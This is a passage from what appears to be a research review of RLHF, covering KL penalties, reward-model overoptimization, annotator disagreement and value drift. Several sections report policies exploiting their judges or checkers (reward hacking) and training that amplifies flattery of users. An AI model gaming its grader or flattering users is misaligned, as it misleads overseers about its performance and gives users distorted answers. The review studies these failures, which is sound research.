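Light tails also don't explain Gao and colleagues' curves. If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold score should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on response quality. For example, if a reward model makes large errors only on middling responses, those responses get the highest scores, and optimizing harder eventually favors them over excellent ones. Measuring the tail alone would not detect this problem.

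Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the tail really is heavy. They raised an ordinary reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which left the ranking of responses unchanged, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. It was much steadier under *Rényi* penalties, which penalize making a rare response common more heavily and are closely related to the χ² penalty. But a score of 2 becomes 256 when raised to the eighth power, and β stayed at 1, so the penalty also became far weaker relative to the top rewards, which may explain some of the collapse.

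If tails matter, the right amount of optimization should differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the shape of the scores for each prompt and select more cautiously when many responses score close to the maximum (their meaning of "heavy tail", since their scores can't exceed 1). Their method did better than fixed rules with a range of models. This suggests that a limit set for each prompt can work, but theirs depends on the scores, not on the votes behind them.

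### Newer models and checkable answers

Recent experiments often find no distance that separates safe from harmful training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeats the test of the KL penalty with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. Policies trained with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 all exploited the judge to a similar degree, as measured by a stronger judge.

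In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a looser limit helped. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using an online version of DPO in which a judge compares new pairs of responses throughout training. The lowest of five β values, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 on a chess-style scale, compared with 357 for a β of 0.1 over the same stretch of training. Their records of KL distance were too heavily processed to show where a peak might lie, and an even lower β might have done harm.

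The same experiments cast doubt on using a judge's accuracy to set the limit. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies reached a higher peak with judges that answered immediately. Policies with these judges also lost less after the peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130. A developer who set a looser limit for the more accurate judge would therefore usually have made the wrong choice. However, the gold model also answered immediately and came from the same family as the judges, which may have skewed the result. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, the result was inconclusive.

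The gold ratings also failed to reflect a fault. In one setting, the policy with the highest gold rating opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, where such repetition would have been rare.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy trained on checkable rewards without a KL penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of responses. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, largely by limiting how much the policy learned overall, so accuracy also stayed within three points of the untrained model.

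*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains when a KL penalty can reduce accuracy. If a checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, the penalty preserves the starting model's mix of correct and wrong answers among those accepted. This helps if training would otherwise drift toward the wrong ones. But training sometimes drifts toward the correct ones, and the penalty then limits the improvement. In one such case, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

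Staying close to the starting model provides only a weak guarantee against overoptimization. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a 2026 analysis of faulty checkers, shows that KL distance limits how much the probability of exploiting the checker can change. If the starting model exploits a flaw once in 1,000 responses, a policy within 0.1 nats can do so at most 4% of the time. The limit rises to 22% within 1 nat and 80% within 5 nats, and beyond 6.9 nats there is no limit. Policies in the summarization experiments moved more than 6.9 nats even with a KL penalty.

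Measuring the checker's errors may predict overoptimization better than measuring distance does. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly, then made the checker worse in seven realistic ways. An audit of the checker's mistakes and a short pilot run let them predict which kind of failure training would produce. Researchers have also proposed warning signs during training. One is a sudden rise in the size of the gradient, which Ackermann and colleagues saw as a policy began to exploit its judge. Another is larger changes in the direction of the updates, which Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

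### The missing experiment

None of these researchers varied both the number of annotators per comparison and how far they agreed, then found the best distance in each case. Aouad and colleagues' setup would need only a few changes to do this. Researchers could draw 1, 3, 10 or 30 votes per comparison from the gold model's probabilities, and rescale those probabilities so that the average vote share is 60%, 80% or 95%. The responses and their true quality would stay the same. For each of the twelve combinations, they would train reward models with several random seeds, train policies with a range of β values, and record the KL distance at which true quality peaks.

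They would need to run the sweep in two ways. The first would hold the number of comparisons fixed, to show whether extra votes justify moving further from the starting model. The second would hold the total number of votes fixed and test ten votes on each of 10,000 comparisons against one vote on each of 100,000, to show whether repeated votes are more useful than wider coverage.

If the right distance depends on the strength of the evidence, the peak should come at a shorter distance when the vote share is 60% than when it is 95%, and extra votes should make up part of the difference. If the best distances all lie within a factor of two of each other, developers using a single limit would lose less than a tenth of the possible gain, and estimating the strength of the feedback would hardly be worth the effort. Some runs should also mix clear and divided comparisons, because a single β already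 lets the policy move further on the clear ones.

A gold model's votes are independent, and adding more always brings the majority closer to the right answer. Human annotators can share a mistake, so researchers would have to repeat at least part of the sweep with people, using questions with checkable answers.

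## Does agreement among annotators show how strong the evidence is?

Agreement among annotators is an unreliable measure of how strong the evidence is. It would be a direct measure if annotators judged independently and were usually right, but they also disagree because they want different things, and they sometimes agree because the same wrong answer appeals to all of them. Even an exact vote share doesn't measure how much better one response is than the other.

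### Disagreement that isn't noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of responses as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then examined 50 disputed pairs from each dataset. The table lists the most common causes they found, and a pair could have several.

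| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How to word a refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most of these are sensible reasons to prefer different responses. But the researchers inferred the reasons from the responses, and agreed only moderately on which ones applied. They did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again, so some of the votes may still have been careless.

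The standard objective moves a policy less on pairs that divide annotators only if the reward model predicts the division. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with eight billion parameters and ran them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained one model on the annotators' combined ratings to predict helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart, on average, when annotators agreed on the winner, and still 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

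The researchers also tested whether a small reward difference could identify these strongly disputed pairs. On their measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on every vote scored 0.44 and 0.49, respectively.

This is a problem for soft labels, which are supposed to make the reward reflect annotators' uncertainty. Training on every vote reduced the reward differences on MultiPref, but by about the same proportion for pairs with a clear winner as for pairs that annotators agreed were tied. The average predicted preference fell from 79% to 67% for clear winners and from 66% to 58% for ties, which roughly halves the log-odds in both cases. A policy trained on these rewards would move less everywhere, much as it would with a higher β.

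Models that predicted a spread as well as an average did better, at 0.62 and 0.58, and a model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are still too low for a developer to rely on them to decide which prompts should move the policy less. Replacing the annotators with a language model would not help either, because a model acting as judge picked a winner about as often in the disputed MultiPref pairs (74%) as in the pairs on which annotators agreed (73%).

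### Keeping a minority view can require moving further

Minority views can nearly disappear in training even when the reward model predicts every vote share exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe *preference collapse*, in which KL-penalized training almost eliminates the response that a minority prefers. If the reference model chooses A and B equally often and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.01, a 51% vote for A produces a policy that chooses A 98% of the time. A reference model that strongly favors B can also outweigh a majority for A.

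Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses:

expected reward + average of −ln π(y).

The second term is the policy's entropy. The new objective is equivalent to the standard one with β set to 1 and a reference model that assigns equal probability to every possible string of tokens. With two responses and Bradley–Terry rewards, the best policy therefore gives each response a probability equal to its share of the votes, regardless of the original reference model's probabilities.

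Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so Xiao and colleagues apply their method only to responses that resemble natural language. In their experiments, it reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The policies came closer to the intended target, but that target includes any errors in the reward model.

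The remedy also reverses the usual link between how much annotators agree and how far the policy moves. Suppose the reference model favors B by nine to one and the annotators split evenly. The standard objective leaves the policy where it is, because an even vote produces no reward difference. Matching the vote requires moving the policy to 50:50, a KL distance of 0.51 nats. An even split is weak evidence about which response is better, but if many people voted, it is strong evidence that the public is divided. Whether the split should move the policy depends on whether the policy ought to reflect which response is better or how divided the public is.

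Statistics can't settle that choice, because an eight-to-two vote on the fiancé prompt is compatible with always recommending candor, recommending it 80% of the time, explaining both views, or asking the user for more detail. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat such choices as problems of social choice, the theory of how to combine conflicting preferences into a collective decision. They argue that developers need a fair and efficient way to combine conflicting labels, and that people who never label anything also have a stake in which labels count and whose judgment to trust. They would decide democratically how much weight each group gets, for example through a council that consults experts.

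Bachmann and colleagues offer criteria for judging such procedures but don't recommend one. Their argument still limits what we can infer from a vote share. If a company hires all its annotators in one country, a thousand votes measure opinion among those annotators very precisely but are weak evidence of what users elsewhere would want.

### When the same mistake appeals to everyone

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, notes that even unanimous annotators may be wrong. Recent research roughly indicates how strongly annotators favor flattering, long and familiar-sounding answers, but most of it measures average tendencies rather than unanimous votes.

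Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied flattery in three datasets, which contain judgments by crowdworkers (HH-RLHF), votes by users of a public website (Chatbot Arena), and judgments by annotators in five countries (Community Alignment). A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user. In tests, about 92% of its verdicts on whether a response showed inappropriate agreement matched people's verdicts.

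| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Preferred response was less agreeable | Difference (points) | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, for example, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The averages support this conclusion, but Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement even more when the user's moral claim was invalid. The Community Alignment results suggest that such a bias depends on who judges and what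 instructions they receive.

A weak bias can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36. If a reward model learned only this average tendency, a policy that started at 50:50 would favor the more agreeable response by 37 to one after training with a β of 0.1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a formal analysis of this amplification. In that analysis, the main condition for the policy to endorse users' views more often is that the starting model's endorsing responses get higher rewards on average than its other responses.

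Experts may also prefer longer text. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. In a follow-up, the researchers generated new versions of the worse documents that were longer than the better ones, and 12 of the attorneys repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with these versions. The attorneys had preferred the better document in 70.3% of these comparisons the first time, but they preferred it in only 43.7% when the worse document was longer.

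The 95% confidence interval for this drop runs from 11 to 41 points. Yang and colleagues caution that the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so the drop doesn't measure bias alone. Among ordinary annotators, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplifies even a slight skew like this. People also differ a good deal on length, which was the most common cause of disputes in *Diverging Preferences*.

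Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examine the preference for familiar-sounding text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct, and measured how probable each response was under a base model. Annotators rated the more probable response as more helpful. In the researchers' model, the reward is

r(y) = true quality + α × ln ref(y),

and their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β.

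Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model produces one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the power is 6, and the policy produces the more familiar joke 92% of the time. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the policy has moved only 0.26 nats. The estimated values of α can't be used directly in this calculation, because the researchers measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response. The researchers matched the pairs on correctness, but the responses in a pair could still differ in quality, for instance if familiar wording is easier to follow.

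Reward models can add biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that they favor neatly structured responses about as much as people do, but that their preferences about vague or jargon-filled responses differ sharply from people's. Checking the annotators would therefore miss some of the bias.

### Why unanimous votes can be the riskiest

A rule based on agreement moves the policy furthest where the annotators' shared bias is strongest. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a flattering but wrong answer to one question, and 60% prefer the right answer to another. From a 50:50 start with β at 1, the policy moves 0.49 nats toward the wrong answer, about 25 times as far as the 0.02 nats it moves toward the right one. If more people voted on the first question, a method that counts votes would allow an even larger move. Majority-vote labels would inflate the reward further, and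 an ensemble of reward models wouldn't reveal the mistake.

A shared mistake can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one. For example, a set of drug-safety questions, each with two possible answers, might contain three kinds. On 5% of the questions, a misleading feature such as a confident tone leads all ten annotators to the wrong answer. On 30%, the right answer is obvious and everyone chooses it. On the remaining 65%, the annotators judge independently and each is right 80% of the time.

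An eight-to-two vote can come only from the 65% of questions, so it favors the majority's answer by about 4,000 to one. Ten independent judgments that agreed would give odds of about a million to one, but here a unanimous vote favors its answer by only 7 to one, because the misleading questions always produce unanimity. Real biases influence votes without fully determining them, so the contrast would usually be less extreme. But the value of a unanimous vote depends on how often annotators agree because the answer is obvious and how often they agree because the question is misleading, and neither rate can be determined from the votes alone.

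### A weak preference or noisy judges?

Votes also don't measure the size of the reward difference between two responses, because they depend only on that difference divided by the noise scale q. If two thirds of annotators prefer A, this ratio is ln 2, or 0.69, but the reward difference could be almost any size. The table shows three possibilities. Its last column gives the probability of A if a policy started at 50:50 and followed the true reward difference with β = 1.

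| Situation | Reward difference | Noise scale q | Votes for A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny difference, very consistent judges | 0.07 | 0.1 | 67% | 52% |
| Moderate difference, ordinary judges | 0.69 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Large difference, erratic judges | 2.77 | 4 | 67% | 94% |

A million votes would measure the 67% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct. One way to find out is to use the anchor labels that Fang and colleagues added, which rate each response on its own. Khorasani and colleagues, who combined margins with a noise scale for each prompt, prove that stated preference strengths could also determine the scale if each rating stands for a known amount of reward and those amounts are sufficiently inconsistent with one another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. The first two margins imply a difference of 2 between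 A and C, so no set of scores can produce all three, and this mismatch supplies the missing unit for the scale.

Real datasets almost never contain such cases. Khorasani and colleagues found 12 suitable prompts among 22,756 in their HelpSteer3 training data and none among 6,765 in HelpSteer2. Even for those 12, the theorem requires the exact score for each comparison, which a few votes can't provide.

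### Evidence that agreement carries information

Agreement can still be informative on average. Khorasani and colleagues audited HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's vote on each comparison and checking whether the strength of the other votes predicted it. They kept only comparisons where all the other annotators had chosen the same response. The hidden vote agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average rating was at most halfway between "slightly better" and "better", and every time when their average was close to "much better".

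Strong preferences predicted the hidden vote 3.65 percentage points more often than weak ones did (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 4.3). The gap is small because weak preferences already predicted the vote very well, with only about 118 of 3,236 hidden votes in that group going the other way. The researchers caution that the strong group's perfect score applies only where the other annotators agreed, and that a strong rating could reflect either a larger difference or less noise.

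Nvidia's filtering of the data makes the result even less informative. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers dropped pairs with widely spread ratings, as they had for HelpSteer2. The released data include pairs whose average rating rounds to zero, so some dissenting votes survived, but only where both other votes were "slightly better". The filter alone guarantees perfect agreement in the strong group, so the audit would have found a difference even if annotators had chosen their strength ratings at random.

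*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a more direct test, though a much smaller one. Ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first rated it "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better". Some of the other judgments may have changed to "about the same". The 15-point gap is in the expected direction, but with 75 comparisons its standard error is about 11 points, so it could easily be chance.

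The result of a vote can also depend heavily on which annotators developers include. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators with highly inconsistent judgments, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people will always flip some close votes, but the paper also reports that the inconsistency was biased in one direction. Collecting more votes from the same annotators would not cancel such a bias.

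### What would settle it

Asking the same people again would separate stable differences of opinion from noise. Suppose response A gets 80% of the votes against response B. If eight people in ten firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B, all of them will repeat their choices. If everyone has an 80% chance of choosing A each time, only 68% will repeat their choice on average (0.8² + 0.2²). The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response again 68% of the time overall, even though they were judging answers to their own questions. If this rate is typical, noise accounts for a large part of many split votes.

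Annotators can each answer consistently and still disagree because the instructions are unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two annotators who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Both would repeat their choices, so a developer might mistake their disagreement for a difference in values. Recording the reasons for each choice would help developers tell the two causes apart, and the HelpSteer3 project already asks annotators for a sentence or two of explanation.

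Written reasons are less useful for detecting a bias that annotators don't notice. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that 90.1% of the reasons mentioned substance such as correctness or clarity, 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned features related to flattery. They take this as a sign that their instructions worked, but a response's style or agreeableness may also influence annotators without their realizing it. Researchers could test this by changing one feature at a time, as the attorneys' study did with length, and comparing the effect on votes with the reasons people give.

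To detect shared mistakes, experts would have to check a random sample of unanimous labels on questions that have a correct answer. They should work from sources rather than only compare the two responses, because they may share the annotators' preference for length. If they checked 300 labels and found 15 wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take 2.5 points. Without other information about a particular question, a unanimous vote would justify odds of at most about 19 to one that the label is right, however many annotators took part. The standard objective, with β at 0.1, trains a model that starts at 50:50 to exceed those odds when 58% of annotators prefer an answer.

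## Does staying close to the starting model limit value drift?

If annotators share a bias, a model trained on their votes may change its positions even on questions they never saw. One argument for a KL penalty is that it should limit such value drift whatever is wrong with the feedback, because a policy held close to the reference model will keep most of that model's stances.

### How much a KL limit can guarantee

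A KL limit caps changes in stance just as it caps how often a policy can exploit a faulty checker. Sorting responses by whether they support a proposal only discards information, so the KL divergence between two models' stances can't exceed the divergence between their full responses. Any given change in stance therefore requires the full responses to diverge by at least some minimum number of nats.

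| Supportive responses before | Supportive responses after | Minimum KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.50 |

Even with a KL penalty, Xu and colleagues' summarization policies moved at least as far from the starting model as any change in the table requires. Developers also average the distance over all training prompts. If one prompt in 100 is about a given issue, raising the model's support for a position from 10% to 90% on those prompts adds less than 0.02 nats to the average. If no training prompt is about the issue, the change adds nothing to the penalty. A KL limit of the usual size therefore guarantees very little about a model's stances, though it might still limit drift in practice.

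### Where the stances come from

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked language models' stances through post-training in *Value Drifts*. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

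They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points.

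The difference comes from the datasets. Among examples on related topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5. A developer who chose WildChat to teach a model to converse would also have taught it to refuse requests the way another company's model did.

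Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed the stances less. The drift wasn't always small, though the researchers describe it as minimal. On one of the datasets, support for climate action rose by 1 point under DPO, 20 points under PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm with a KL penalty), and 27 points under SimPO (a relative of DPO that uses no reference model).

The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly differed in style and rarely in values. To test whether this was why stances moved so little, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then always marked the same side as preferred. The table shows how far the favored stance rose, in percentage points, for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

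| Topic | Stance the data favored | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | 5 | 44 | 24 |
| Climate action | Opposition | 4 | 57 | 2 |

Preference training can overturn stances when the feedback is about values. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and they found that weakening the penalty with a lower β let stances drift further. This is the best direct evidence that the penalty limits value drift. But PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points in another of their fine-tuned models. They also trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

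Their DPO results also differ from the usual account of β, in which a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, since a smaller β kept stances closer to it. This may be because the labels always favored one side, so the drift depended on the speed of training, which a higher β can increase early on.

For limits on how far a model moves, timing matters most. The KL penalty normally applies only after supervised fine-tuning, so a strict penalty preserves whatever stances the model learned from the fine-tuning data. Tying β, the penalty's weight, to the strength of the preference feedback wouldn't change that, because the model learns those stances before preference training begins.

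### Does a 70% majority produce a 70% model?

If a model moved in proportion to the evidence, training it on answers that favor one side 70% of the time should make it lean that way about 70% of the time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* Theirs is the only experiment described here that varies the share of feedback favoring each side in small steps, holds the prompts and the number of examples fixed, and measures the resulting opinions.

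The team, led from Kyoto University, used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair of groups, they kept only questions on which the two majorities were on opposite sides of the scale. They rewrote half of these questions in 25 ways each for training and used the other half for testing. They gave each training example the majority answer of one group or the other, and varied the first group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

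They trained three base models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with seven or eight billion parameters) along five paths. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers, in this case eight, and scores each against the group's average. The last stage used the chosen mixture, and earlier stages used a balanced one.

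To measure a model's leaning, they took its most likely answer to each question and calculated how often it matched the first group, leaving out answers that matched neither. Amplification is how far this figure goes beyond the share in the training data. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, for example, the fine-tuned Llama model's answers matched the Democratic ones 72% of the time, an amplification of 12 points. The table averages amplification over the unequal mixtures, excluding 0% and 100%.

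| Training path | Average on questions covered in training (points) | Range over models and pairs of groups | Average on other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

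On average, all five paths amplified the majority on covered questions. On other questions, the models still leaned toward the majority, but by less than its share of the data. This leaning followed the mixture between about 30% and 70% and then leveled off.

The scores for covered questions overstate the distortion because they use only the model's most likely answer. A model that had learned a 70:30 split perfectly on every question would still pick the majority's answer every time, which would count as 30 points of amplification. Across all the mixtures in the table, such a model would average 25 points, more than any path did. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell, most of all for fine-tuning alone, but it remained positive for every path.

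DPO also made the models more confident in individual answers. After balanced training, the fine-tuned models' confidence was equivalent to a probability of at most about 79% on one answer to a two-option question, and adding DPO raised this to about 95%. Chance may explain some of the increase. If the researchers assigned answers at random, 42% of questions would have had a split of 15 to 10 or wider among their 25 versions. With the β of 0.1 used here, DPO's formula turns a 15-to-10 split into odds of 58 to 1. A dataset that is balanced overall can therefore still make a model nearly certain of an answer that was favored by chance.

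DPO followed by GRPO may score low because GRPO barely changed the models, rather than because this path tracks the evidence well. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO left the models so confident that their eight sampled answers hardly differed. If all eight are the same, they earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to train on and the model stays near its balanced starting point.

When the models reasoned before answering, their leanings stayed close to the mixture. Amplification mostly disappeared, and it turned negative for the two paths ending in DPO. The models were still almost certain of each answer after reasoning, so the better match came from siding with different groups on different questions.

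It is less clear that the models learned opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, which suggests that the models partly learned which option number to pick. On religion, evangelicals' answer had the higher number on 67% of covered questions, so a general habit of choosing high numbers could carry over even to new questions. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by judging free text.

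The experiment also did not test the effect of the KL penalty, since GRPO ran without one and DPO always used the same β. The results show that current methods don't move models in proportion to the share of feedback, but they don't show whether a different β would help.

### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues then tried to reverse a preference. They fine-tuned Llama on each party mixture, then trained each resulting model further on every mixture. The table shows the two most extreme starting models and the share of opposing answers that brought them near balance, with 40% to 60% of their answers favoring each party.

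| Further training | Start: only Republican answers | Start: only Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | Between 60% and 70% |
| GRPO | None was enough, not even 100% | 80% or more |

A second round of fine-tuning moved the model to the new mixture, wherever it started. DPO combined the new answers with the old preference, much as Bayes' rule would. With β at 0.1, DPO's formula implies that a 60% majority can cancel starting odds of 58:1, and a 70% majority can cancel about 4,800:1. Such odds are plausible for a model that has seen only one side's answers. Supporters of the Bayesian view want this behavior, but it means that a developer who collects perfectly balanced feedback to correct a biased model will hardly change it.

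GRPO kept the model close to its starting point without any KL penalty. It can only reward answers that the model samples. If a model gives the opposing answer once in a thousand tries, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight samples contain that answer. Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences even harder to remove. When DPO came first, 4 of 11 Llama starting models failed to reach balance with any mixture, as did 5 of 11 for Qwen3 and 8 of 11 for OLMo 2.

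Two models with the same political leaning can also differ in how easily it is reversed. The researchers halved the change that the last training stage had made to the models' weights. In Llama models that further training had turned from Republican to Democratic, 59% of Democratic answers flipped back, compared with 1% in models that had leaned Democratic from the start. Measuring present stances, or distance from the latest reference model, would not reveal this difference.

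Stances can even spread through data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings answer general-knowledge, common-sense and math questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The paired teachers' leanings differed by 63 points on average, and their students' leanings differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points in the same direction. The effect is small, but no rule based on the strength of feedback would catch it, because nobody gave feedback on the opinions that changed.

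### Distance and forgetting

There is more research on a related side effect, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or software tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings for each. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier performance on unrelated tests.

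To find out why, the researchers built a small problem that they could train to completion. A simple network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so each image had several correct answers. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had also learned to classify. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. The size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%.

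The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the curve, because they changed the distance on purpose and forgetting changed with it.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find the policy nearest the starting model that solves the task. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers raises the correct ones to 75% and 25%. The resulting policy is a KL distance of 0.92 nats from the starting model, and no policy that is always right can be closer. Training on demonstrations that show only the rarer answer would move the model 2.3 nats for the same accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions,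 that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the nearest solution.

For language models, the curve explained 71% of the variation. The researchers don't know why a shift on the new task disrupts old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The divergence from the original model to the trained one predicted forgetting best. The usual penalty uses the opposite direction, which did almost as well in the small problem (93%). Their tests measured skills and knowledge, not stances, so applying the result to value drift assumes that opinions fade in the same way as skills, which nobody has shown.

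In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning, but they attribute this to training on the model's own current responses. After fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions written up by a larger model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on others, including two safety tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on responses the model generated anew before each pass through the data gave much of the same protection against forgetting.

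Both groups therefore recommend training on the model's own responses, but they disagree about the role of distance. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. The result that fits worst with Shenfeld and colleagues' account came from fine-tuning models on correct responses from the original model. By Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, these responses are the closest possible target, yet the models still forgot a great deal. The trained models may have overshot that target, since a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, though it also reduced the gains on the new task. Either way, choosing a nearby target isn't enough to keep a model close to where it started.

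### When narrow training spoils everything else

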